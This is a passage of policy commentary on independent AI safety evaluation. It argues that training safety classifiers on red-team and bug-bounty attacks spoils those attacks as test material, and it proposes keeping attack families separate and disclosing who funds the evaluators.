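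Sponsorship threatens the scores less than training on the attacks does. A developer can pay for prizes without learning anything about the attacks, although an evaluator that depends on developers for income may be reluctant to publish bad results about them. Training on the attacks changes what the score means, whoever paid for them. Developers have good reasons to do it. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page described plans to update its classifiers regularly with findings from bug bounties and from internal and external red-teaming. These updates should make the classifiers safer, but evaluators can't use those findings as fresh attacks afterwards.

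Evaluators who supply attacks for both training and testing should therefore not use any family of attacks for both. They should also publish who funded each test and which developers have received its attacks.

A government institute could hold some opponents without depending on developers for money. CAISI says it will receive data from the contest with 13 models, including the participants' attack strategies, and use it to improve its security tests. Several AI developers took part in that research, so the attacks may not stay new for long. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators with deeper access to AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence.
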